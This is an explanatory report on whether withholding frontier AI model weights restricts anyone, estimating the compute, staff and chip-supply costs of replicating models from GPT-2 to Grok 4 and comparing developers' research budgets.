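# Compute, Data and Talent Costs as Barriers to Replicating Frontier AI Models

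## The argument over withholding weights, and what replication means

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at a given date. The company that builds one can keep it on its own servers and answer customers' requests from there, or it can publish its weights (the numbers that make up the model), which lets anyone run a copy. A common argument for publishing is that withholding the weights is futile because others will soon build the same thing. The usual reply is that very few organisations can pay for the computing power, data and staff needed for that, so withholding the weights does keep the capability from everyone else. Both are claims about cost, which outsiders can estimate at least roughly.

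### Weights, and how training produces them

The numbers in the file are the model's weights, also called parameters. A language model represents text as numbers, then uses its weights in a long sequence of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for every word that might come next. Training is the search for weights that give good probabilities. In pretraining, software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its probabilities with the word that came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made that word more probable. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that was trained this way on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages.

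Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training adjusts the same weights using demonstrations of good answers, people's judgements about which answer is better, and tasks that a program can grade. Today's assistants and agents depend on this second stage, which GPT-2 did not have.

The weights contain everything a model learned in training, so anyone who copies the file gets the results without paying for the work and can train the model further. OpenAI reported in November 2019 that researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism had further trained copies of GPT-2 on four ideological positions, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and that the resulting models could generate propaganda for each.

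An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Users can modify it, subject to the licence, but they do not necessarily get the training code, detailed information about the data or the complete recipe, as The Business Times' *The AI price war has begun* points out. The developer permanently gives up control, because it cannot delete copies from other people's disks the way it can close a customer's account on its own servers. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, by Heim and Pilz, therefore calls the release of parameters irreversible. Withholding is easier to undo, sometimes against the developer's will. Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). A developer who withholds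 weights can still publish them later, and that option has value unless waiting achieves nothing.

### The futility argument and the cost reply

EleutherAI, a collective that began in July 2020 as a chat group of people who wanted to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open, made the strongest case against withholding weights in a post on why it would release such a model. It argued that publishing the GPT-3 paper did more than 99% of the damage, because the paper showed that a simple, known design works if it is made large enough. After that, developers mainly needed money to build a similar model, and hardly anything could stop a well-funded actor from doing so; the post lists six comparable models from other developers. EleutherAI added that the worst 1% of dangerous actors are probably responsible for more than 99% of the harm. It concluded that withholding weights fails to stop these actors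 and keeps safety researchers with small budgets from getting the models they need to study.

The inference also depends on a premise EleutherAI leaves unstated, that the worst actors are the ones with money. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, had already supplied this premise during the GPT-2 dispute. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), he thought the most likely serious abuse was a foreign power paying for a disinformation campaign.

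Others reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in a July 2024 letter that closing models "will not work" because most technology companies' security is far too weak to stop China from stealing their weights. In the passages Time quoted, he predicted that if models were closed, a few big companies and America's adversaries would have access, while start-ups and universities would not. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that controls on nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb depends on enriched uranium, and that AI has no such physical bottleneck.

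Those who make the cost reply accept much of this. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student who defended OpenAI in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, conceded that governments and large corporations could easily fund their own version, and that a copy would probably be online within months. But on this view, the ability of well-funded actors to build a model doesn't support EleutherAI's further claim that "just about anyone can". EleutherAI's own record counts against that claim. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, while the largest model that EleutherAI lists from its early years, GPT-NeoX-20B of early 2022, had 20 billion.

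Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* finds, in case studies of GPT-3's imitators, that access to compute was the main obstacle, followed by expertise, which is consistent with the cost reply. But publicity about GPT-3's capabilities did the most to speed imitators up, and DeepMind and Google's laboratories seem to have been held back by not realising how useful such models are. EleutherAI's point about the secret therefore fits those laboratories well, but it is a rather poor fit for a group without their data centres.

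Neither camp's position is absolute. EleutherAI wrote that it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, because nobody could know what it might do. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). In August 2026, Meta released a small open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and promised bigger ones. By then, according to Reuters, he based his case for open weights on Chinese competition and the danger of concentrating AI in few hands. Both arguments can hold even if withholding weights works.

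### GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a 124-million-parameter version, citing the risk of deceptive or abusive text at scale. It withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers had the technical capacity to copy the work, but wrote that its strategy "limits the initial set of organizations who may choose to do this" while others discussed the implications. In May it turned the decision into what it called a staged release, publishing versions with 355 million parameters that month, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

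Howard estimated the cost of replicating GPT-2 the day after the announcement. Training OpenAI's previous model had taken 8 graphics processors a month, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed it would take 80 processors a month. A server with eight processors rented for about $5,300 a month, so ten would cost roughly $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He expected it to take at least a couple of months before someone succeeded, and he welcomed that delay. He also expected the cost to exclude small organisations that could not find $100,000 or so, which he thought was a problem because defenders would be among them.

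By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had yet published a full-sized model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who later co-founded EleutherAI, trained a full-sized model on at least as much hardware as OpenAI had used, but reported poor results in an *Addendum* to his original post. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage, his model had a perplexity of 109.47, against GPT-2's 8.63. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words that would make the prediction as uncertain, so lower is better. Leahy attributed the gap to training details that OpenAI had not disclosed, and he decided not to release the model.

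Later in August two master's students at Brown University did release their replication of GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that the pair had no prior experience in language modelling, adapted the published code of a similar model called Grover, rebuilt the dataset from links on Reddit, and got perplexities close to GPT-2's on most tests. They put the cost of training at about $50,000. They justified publishing with the futility argument that if two students could replicate the model, an overwhelming number of others could too.

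The figure agrees with Howard's, but it is only the students' own estimate of what the cloud computing was worth, which Google had provided free. It leaves out their time and the work that had gone into Grover. The delay of about six months is also hard to attribute to a compute price of $50,000 alone. Voluntary restraint was part of the reason, as several groups had the means to replicate the model and held back, Leahy among them, and the makers of Grover chose a staged release of their own.

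In OpenAI's final report on GPT-2, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) sorted possible abusers into three tiers: people with little skill or money, people with moderate skills who could build a malicious product, and state-sponsored or similarly equipped groups. They judged that staged release would mainly affect the first two tiers. They also wrote that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy for GPT-2, since motivated actors could replicate it anyway. Their monitoring of public forums found minimal evidence of planned misuse, though they admitted that it would not reveal what states were doing. So the episode is decent evidence about how fast others could copy a cheap model, but very weak evidence about whether withholding the weights prevented any harm. The price of copying GPT-2 has since fallen sharply. By May 2024 one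 could retrain the smallest version for $20 (Willison, 2024), but frontier models now cost far more to train than GPT-2 did.

### Two targets

Replication can mean matching the frontier as it moves, or reaching a fixed capability some time after it first appeared. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model in which an actor can do the second without the first. As chips and training methods improve, a given level of performance takes less investment, so more actors can reach it (the access effect). A given investment also yields more performance (the performance effect), which helps the leaders too. In the paper's illustration, a large investor reaches some capability first. An actor with a moderate budget reaches it later, but by then the large investor has something substantially stronger.

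The model assumes that everyone shares the efficiency gains and that budgets stay constant. Heim and Pilz add that the largest investors have historically raised their spending much faster than others, which widens the gap. Even without this faster spending growth, others can eventually match every capability that the frontier has passed without catching up to the frontier itself.

Which target matters depends on the harm. If a certain level of capability is enough to help someone make a biological weapon, it remains dangerous even when it is two generations old, so the target is that fixed level and the concern is when it becomes affordable. In computer security, relative position also matters, because a defender with a better model may find and repair flaws before an attacker with a weaker one exploits them. The price of today's frontier therefore does little to rebut the futility argument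 without evidence of how long a given capability stays expensive.

Some authors treat that interval as the whole purpose of withholding weights. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the staged release of GPT-2 as an attempt to allow time for testing and for society to adapt. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, rejects trying to keep capabilities from spreading and proposes using the "adaptation buffer" between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, similarly argue that controlling diffusion becomes less feasible as developers multiply. Withholding can still be useful, because a buffer exists only while something, usually cost, keeps the capability scarce.

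### Four routes to a capability

An actor who wants the capabilities of a withheld model may train an equally capable one, which is called independent replication. The actor avoids the cost of discovering what works, because the leading developer has already shown that the approach works, but still has to find the compute, data and staff.

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, avoids part of the cost of data because the leading developer's model generates examples that people would otherwise have to produce. An actor using distillation still needs a base model, some compute, and access to the outputs.

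Downloading an equivalent open-weight model avoids every training cost. It depends entirely on another developer's decision to publish.

The last route is to obtain the original weights through theft, a leak or an agreement. This avoids the same costs, but the actor has to get hold of the file. OpenAI shared the larger GPT-2 models with outside partners before release, and Solaiman and colleagues noted that each added partner makes a hack or leak more likely. Zuckerberg's argument about China concerns only this route, so the price of training is irrelevant to it. Whichever route an actor takes, it still has to pay for serving (running the finished model).

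### The restricted group

These distinctions allow a definition of whom withholding restricts. Let S be the cost of running the model, T(t) the cost of training its equal at time t, by whichever of replication and distillation is cheaper, and B an actor's budget. Withholding restricts the actors for whom

S ≤ B < T(t).

An actor with less than S could not use the weights. An actor with T(t) or more can train an equivalent model without them, although training takes time and money. The actors in between form the restricted group, and each stays in it until T(t) falls to B or someone else releases an equivalent. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, RAND, 2026) uses a related model, in which actors weigh the value of a capability against the cost of acquiring it, and the number who find it worthwhile grows steadily as costs fall.

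The definition does not depend on motive, so a university laboratory and a criminal gang with equal budgets are equally restricted. It excludes any actor who can steal the weights, whatever its budget. It also concerns possession of the weights rather than use of the model. Paying customers can use many closed models under the developer's rules and monitoring, but they cannot modify them freely or run them unobserved.

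A hypothetical gang has $2 million. Running a certain withheld model would cost it $200,000, but training an equivalent would cost $100 million when the model appears. The gang can afford to train its own once that cost falls by a factor of 50. If the cost halves every year, this takes log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 years. Doubling the gang's budget would shorten the wait by only one year, while a cost that halved every six months would cut it to less than three years. If another company publishes an equivalent model after eighteen months, the gang waits only eighteen months, regardless of what training costs by then.

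## What one frontier training run costs

The $100 million bill in the gang's example is hypothetical. For real models, the part of T(t) that outsiders can estimate best is the final training run, which produces the released model. Its cost excludes staff, data, earlier experiments and failed runs, so independent replication would cost at least this much.

### From parameters to dollars

Three formulas lead from the size of a model to a price:

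compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

GPU-hours = compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

Compute is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per weight to predict the next token. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many operations, so the total is about six FLOP per weight per token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token, and the calculation counts only those weights, called active parameters.

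The usual chip for training is a GPU, or graphics processor. Its peak speed is the number of operations per second it could perform if it never had to wait for data. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic for Nvidia's H100 and for the H800, which Nvidia sold in China. Real runs fall well short of this peak because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. The fraction of the peak that a run achieves is called its utilisation. It is typically 30–50% in large runs, according to Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that keeps the main public database of training runs.

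### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and disclosed enough to check the arithmetic. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and its pretraining covered 14.8 trillion tokens. The compute was therefore

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

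Counting all 671 billion parameters would give a result 18 times too high.

DeepSeek also reports the GPU-hours, so utilisation can be calculated instead of guessed. Pretraining took 2.664 million H800 hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total of 2.788 million hours comes to $5.576 million. Dividing the compute by the pretraining hours gives 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, or 35% of the 16-bit peak. That is a realistic speed, so the reported hours are at least consistent with the reported size of the model. DeepSeek did part of the arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format, and utilisation would look lower against that format's higher peak, but the hours and cost would be the same.

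The $5.576 million is DeepSeek's own claim, calculated by assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek says it ran the job on its own cluster of 2,048 chips, so no one paid exactly that sum. Denain and Wu allow a range of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, which would put the run between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. DeepSeek warns that its figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. The very small post-training figure also omits the cost of an early version of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used to train V3.

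Even so, many companies and some universities could have afforded the final run. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model performed about as well as leading closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", a remark that Epoch AI cites. If both developers' claims are right and cover roughly the same costs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost several times as much to train as DeepSeek's final run.

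### Grok 4

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, roughly 150 times as much as DeepSeek-V3, and lists its training run as the largest known. If each GPU achieved 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of the H100's 16-bit peak, the run would have taken 347 million GPU-hours and cost about $700 million at $2 an hour.

Epoch AI's own estimate is lower, at $490 million. It is based on almost the same price, between $1.90 and $2.20 an hour, but only 246 million H100-hours. To perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, each chip would have had to average 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 57% of the 16-bit peak, which is above the usual range. Perhaps xAI used a lower-precision format, or one of the estimates is off. Both the operation count and the hours are based largely on public statements by xAI that Epoch calls vague.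 A reasonable central estimate is $500 million to $700 million, but the true figure could easily be outside that range.

The cost rises in proportion to the hourly price and falls in proportion to utilisation. For a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s, the formulas give:

| Utilisation | GPU-hours | Cost at $1.50 an hour | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 936 million | $1.40 billion | $1.87 billion | $2.81 billion |
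| 30% | 468 million | $0.70 billion | $0.94 billion | $1.40 billion |
| 40% | 351 million | $0.53 billion | $0.70 billion | $1.05 billion |
| 50% | 281 million | $0.42 billion | $0.56 billion | $0.84 billion |

The highest figure is nearly seven times the lowest for the same amount of computation. The 15% row is probably too pessimistic for ordinary pretraining on H100s. Denain and Wu use 15% as the low end for H800s, which have slower memory and links between chips.

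Chips are much less busy during reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on graded tasks, because the model has to write out long answers before it can learn from them. Denain and Wu give two ranges for utilisation at this stage, 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix, which shows how little outsiders know about it. If half of a run's operations ran at 10% utilisation and half at 40%, the run would cost two and a half times as much as one at 40% throughout. A cost estimate based only on total FLOP can therefore be far too low for a model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

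Utilisation also depends on engineering skill. A newcomer who gets 20% utilisation pays twice as much to train the same model as an experienced team that gets 40% from the same chips.

### The historical baseline

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough study of past costs. It covers 45 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive when released. A revised version covers 41 models and reaches nearly the same results.

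The preferred method in "The rising costs of training frontier AI models" counts the value the hardware lost during each run, plus electricity. Chips lose value mainly because newer ones do more work per dollar, and the paper assumes a decline of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 28%. By this method, AlphaGo Zero, the most expensive run of 2017, cost $600,000, and GPT-4 cost $40 million. The cost of a frontier run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. The paper's revised version gives the same rate, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9.

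Repricing the runs at cloud rental rates as a check gave a growth rate of 2.6 times a year, or 2.5 in the revision, but the costs were about twice as high on average. The choice of method therefore affects the estimated cost of a single model much more than the trend. Excluding Google's models has a larger effect on the trend, raising the growth rate to about 2.9 times a year. Their costs are partly guesswork because Google trains on TPUs, chips that it designs itself and does not sell.

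Individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. Cottier and colleagues give a 90% interval of 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate for models trained on GPUs, so GPT-4's run could have cost from $12 million to $160 million. The estimates tended to be lower than the costs developers had published. Training Meta's OPT-175B, an attempt to replicate GPT-3, took 793.5 hours at a logged cost of about $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The cloud method gave $1.5 million and the preferred method $700,000.

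The study also estimated the full cost of developing GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, including experiments and staff. Salaries and equity for research and engineering staff made up 29–49% of the total, computing hardware 47–64% and energy only 2–6%. Without equity, the staff share was 19–33%. If these shares are right, including staff pay and equity makes the total roughly 1.4 to 2 times the cost of computing alone.

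Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, hardware costs over the whole of development rose from $4 million to $90 million, but the number of named contributors also rose, from 25 to 284, and the staff share changed little. Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, 49%, which the authors consider unusual, partly because Google's chips are cheap for Google and partly because the Gemini paper names 941 contributors. The authors had to guess how much time each person spent on a model (for the other three, typically a fifth of a working year) and what each person earned. Because the staff shares depend on these guesses and cover only four models, they are rough, and the authors warn against projecting them onto later models.

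### Owned, leased and rented chips

An owner's hourly cost depends mostly on the chip's price and age. Cottier and colleagues put the price of Nvidia's A100, the chip before the H100, at $15,000 in 2020. They multiply this by about 1.66 for the rest of the server and 1.23 for the network, which gives roughly $30,600 per chip. On their depreciation schedule, a new A100 loses about $1.13 of value an hour. Each hour takes a fixed share of the remaining value, so after two years, when the chip has lost nearly half its value, the hourly loss falls to about $0.59.

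Someone who rents a chip also pays for the building, the provider's staff, the chip's idle hours and the provider's profit. The final training run of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, took 1.16 million A100-hours, which Cottier and colleagues price at about $0.8 million for an owner and $1.99 million at cloud rates. They put the actual cost at about $1.2 million, based on the project's grant and energy records. Their owner estimates are generally somewhat too low because the method leaves out the data-centre building and the people who run it.

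Long leases usually cost less per hour than short rentals. Cottier and colleagues used the three-year commitment price as their default because cloud companies often quoted them prices well below the public list. An actor who wants to rent thousands of chips for two months, and has no other business to offer the provider, may not get such terms.

Buying the hardware is the most expensive way to start. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, twenty times the $40 million they attribute to the training run. A company that already has the data centre can use the hardware for other work after the run, but a new entrant who cannot rent has to raise the whole $800 million first. Google avoids part of this expense. Cottier and colleagues put the cost of each of its TPUs at about $5,000, when a comparable GPU would have sold for around $12,000. They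 estimate that training Gemini Ultra cost $30 million, less than the $40 million for GPT-4, although it took more compute.

The gap between the cost of owning chips and renting them varies. For Grok 4, Epoch AI calculated the cost from rental prices and again from depreciation and electricity, and got $490 million both times. A company that could have rented out its chips also gives up that income when it trains on them, so the rental price is often a fair measure of what the run costs the company.

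### How fast the price is rising

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Spending has risen more slowly because chips now deliver more performance per dollar. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year and that chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49 times a year since 2023. These figures are roughly consistent, since 5 divided by 1.49 is about 3.4.

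This is faster than the 2.4 times a year that Cottier and colleagues found, probably in part because their series starts in 2016 and covers other kinds of model. After three years, a frontier run costs 14 times as much if costs grow 2.4 times a year, and 43 times as much if they grow 3.5 times a year. At either rate, an actor whose budget only doubles every year quickly falls behind the frontier.

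Developers have increased training compute by using more and better chips and by training for longer. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Runs can't keep lengthening indefinitely, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods and overtake a run already under way. Epoch puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months and expects the frontier to reach that limit around 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. After that, any increase in GPU-hours will require a proportional increase in the number of chips. A larger cluster costs more to acquire even when total GPU-hours stay the same, so the up-front cost would start to rise faster relative to the cost of the run.

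Individual models deviate from the trend. Epoch AI judges that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's because it concentrated on post-training. Projecting from GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues expected the costliest publicly announced model to cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Their trend implies about $310 million for July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Grok 4's estimated cost was higher, but the difference is well within the uncertainty of such estimates.

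No known run has cost more since then. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg finds that the highest training cost in Epoch's database, in 2023 dollars, rose roughly tenfold from GPT-4 to July 2026. Over those three years and four months, it only doubled each year on average. The slowdown may be real, but it could equally come from gaps in the data.

As the record rises, runs that were once exceptional also become more common. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That much compute costs about $140 million on the assumptions used above for Grok 4. Epoch AI extrapolates that there will be around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A few developers could account for most of them, but the projection still suggests that a training cost of $140 million won't keep a capability exclusive for long.

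### Why the closed models of 2026 have no reliable price

The formulas need either a parameter count and a token count, or the number of chips and the length of the run. Developers of closed models often publish none of these, so Epoch AI has to infer training compute from test scores. It fits a curve to models whose compute is known and reads off the compute that would normally produce the new model's score. When Epoch tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average and 4.6 for DeepSeek-V2.

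Training compute is even harder to infer from test scores for reasoning models, because they reach high scores partly by doing more computation while they answer. Epoch does not use test scores to estimate their training compute. It also avoided doing so for Gemini 2.0 Pro, since training methods had improved and the older curve would have overstated the compute. Its mid-2025 list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP has no estimates for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its figure for Claude Opus 4 is labelled "speculative". The leading closed models of 2026 are also reasoning models, so test scores are of little use in estimating their training compute.

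Executives' remarks provide some information about costs, but they are not reliable. In April 2024, according to Cottier and colleagues, Amodei said that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, a year later, is half that. Either Amodei's prediction was too early, he was counting more than a final run, or a developer has carried out a larger run whose cost outsiders cannot estimate.

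The leading developers could certainly afford a final training run costing several times as much as Grok 4's. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is about twenty times the estimate for Grok 4, though it is not the price of any one model.

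## What a whole research programme costs, and who can get the chips

A bill like Anthropic's covers serving customers as well as the experiments and failed runs that come before a final run. Anyone trying to replicate a model independently may have to repeat some of that earlier work.

### The computing behind a final run

Before a large run, a developer trains many smaller models to test changes to the design, the data and the training settings. A change that helps a small model may not help a large one, so the developer retests promising changes on increasingly large models. According to Epoch AI, people in the industry often call these experiments "derisking runs". Some large runs fail, and others produce models that the developer never releases.

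Developers also use existing models to write synthetic training data for a new model, such as worked solutions to mathematical problems. Evaluation takes computing too, because developers have to run each candidate model on large sets of test questions, often at several points during training.

### Three companies' research budgets

Denain and Wu estimated how much of this computing goes to final runs at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Chinese companies disclosed their spending on R&D compute (all the computing used to develop models) when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. OpenAI's total of roughly $5 billion is an outside estimate by Epoch AI, based on reports in The Information and The New York Times. Those reports put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research spending spread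 over several years.

For the final runs, Denain and Wu converted each released model's estimated FLOP to dollars. They repeated the conversion 50,000 times, each time drawing the utilisation and hourly chip price from plausible ranges. Companies pay for a model's computing some months before they release it, so Denain and Wu matched each spending period to the models released one quarter later.

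| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | about $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Spending period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Release dates of the models counted | April 2024 to March 2025 | 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |

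The share of R&D compute used for final runs is least certain for MiniMax. It includes Hailuo 02, a video generator whose final run cost between $5 million and $51 million (90% interval). At the top of that range, final runs would take nearly half of MiniMax's R&D compute. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2% (interval 6.4% to 23.5%). Denain and Wu treat this as a lower bound because the R&D total still includes the experiments for Hailuo.

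Z.ai's total covers only the fees it paid to outside computing providers, although the company also owns and leases some equipment. Its full R&D cost was therefore higher, and the share spent on final runs may be lower than 12.3%.

All three shares are shares of spending. Because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

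### Whether a follower can skip the experiments

If nine tenths of the money goes to finding out what works, a follower who already knows what works could save most of it. Followers can learn something about how a developer built the leading model from papers, rumours and the model's behaviour.

The possible saving is easy to calculate. Let F be the cost of the final run, s its share of the leader's R&D compute, and k the fraction of the remaining computing that the follower has to repeat. The follower's computing then costs

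F + k × F × (1 − s) ÷ s.

Suppose F is $490 million, Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, and s is 10%, as at OpenAI. Nobody outside xAI knows its actual ratio. A follower who had to repeat everything would pay $4.9 billion, one who had to repeat half would pay $2.7 billion, and one who had to repeat a tenth would pay about $930 million. The $4.9 billion figure is probably too high for replicating one model, because a company's annual research budget also pays for work on later models and other products.

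Denain and Wu looked for evidence of such savings. If followers can skip experiments, final runs should take a larger share of their budgets than of OpenAI's. MiniMax seems to fit this prediction, but the fit depends heavily on Hailuo, and Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax may also have had unusual help, since Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive, which seems right given only three companies and such wide error margins.

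The ratio is also a rather poor test. A follower with smaller final runs can use smaller experiments, so it could save a lot of money while its ratio stayed the same. Z.ai spent about $190 million on R&D compute other than final runs, while OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion. Z.ai could have spent less because it learned from the leaders' experiments, or because it was aiming at less capable models. The totals in the listing documents can't separate these explanations, because they don't show what each company spent on experiments to reach the same capability.

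The two Chinese budgets show that a company can run a complete research programme on a small fraction of OpenAI's spending. MiniMax's R&D compute cost about one thirty-fifth as much as OpenAI's, and Z.ai's about one twenty-third. But each company spent several times as much on R&D compute as on its final runs. A budget that covers only the final run therefore leaves no room for the mistakes that a newcomer without a working training system will make.

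### What the leaders spend now

The budgets in Epoch's comparison are already old. More recent figures are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports from the filing that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, of which $2.38 billion went to serving customers. The total for the first half of 2025 was $2.33 billion.

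The filing doesn't give a figure for research. Tom's Hardware subtracted the cost of serving customers and an estimate of at most $640 million for free use of Claude, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. This outside estimate includes Anthropic employees' use of Claude in their own work, not all of which a follower would need to reproduce. It also combines final runs with experiments, so it can't be used to check Denain and Wu's ratios. Still, it covers only six months and is about twelve times the estimated cost of Grok 4's run.

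Anthropic added third-quarter results in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Compute and infrastructure costs for the first nine months came to $18.808 billion, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. Subtracting the first half confirms the figure of nearly $10 billion for the third quarter. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, annualises this to close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These are the company's own figures, and the interim accounts are unaudited, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

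Less is public about OpenAI. It spent about $34 billion in 2025, including roughly $19 billion on research and development, according to audited figures obtained by the Financial Times and summarised in The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). The $19 billion includes staff as well as computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and that research and serving each took about half of its computing in 2025. Those figures imply about $8 billion of R&D compute in 2025, up from $5 billion the year before.

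An actor trying to keep up with the frontier has to compete with budgets of this size. The budgets of MiniMax and Z.ai are a better guide to what it might cost to reach a capability from 2024.

### Why money alone does not buy a cluster

Even an actor with enough money needs to obtain enough chips. The table of Grok 4's possible costs gives 351 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. A developer would need about 162,000 H100s running continuously to finish in 90 days, or about 54,000 to finish in nine months, the longest run that Epoch AI considers worthwhile.

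The leading developers already have enough chips for this. At the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimates, OpenAI used computing capacity equal to 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, 615,000. The ranges are wide; Google DeepMind's, for example, is 1 million to 2.5 million. The 90-day run would occupy about 9% of OpenAI's capacity, but it would need about 80 times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3.

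A newcomer has to get those chips in a market where large customers book far ahead. Anthropic usually reserves most of its capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Its contracts and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, total about $895.4 billion, and it expects to spend about half of that before the end of 2030. Tom's Hardware reports that under its agreements with Google and Amazon, Anthropic must pay a minimum amount whether or not it uses the capacity, and can leave only if the supplier seriously breaches the agreement and doesn't fix the breach. Few suppliers would accept such a promise from a company without large revenues or rich backers.

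Short-term rental avoids the long commitment but costs more. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, about half of its total for the quarter, and Rijo quotes the company as saying that this capacity costs "significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. A newcomer may therefore have to pay well above the $2 an hour assumed for Grok 4.

Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported in April 2026 that the largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion that year and still weren't buying enough compute to meet demand. In 2025 the main limits on chip production were advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and the high-bandwidth memory itself, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Cloud companies can't remove such limits quickly by spending more, because manufacturers need time to add capacity.
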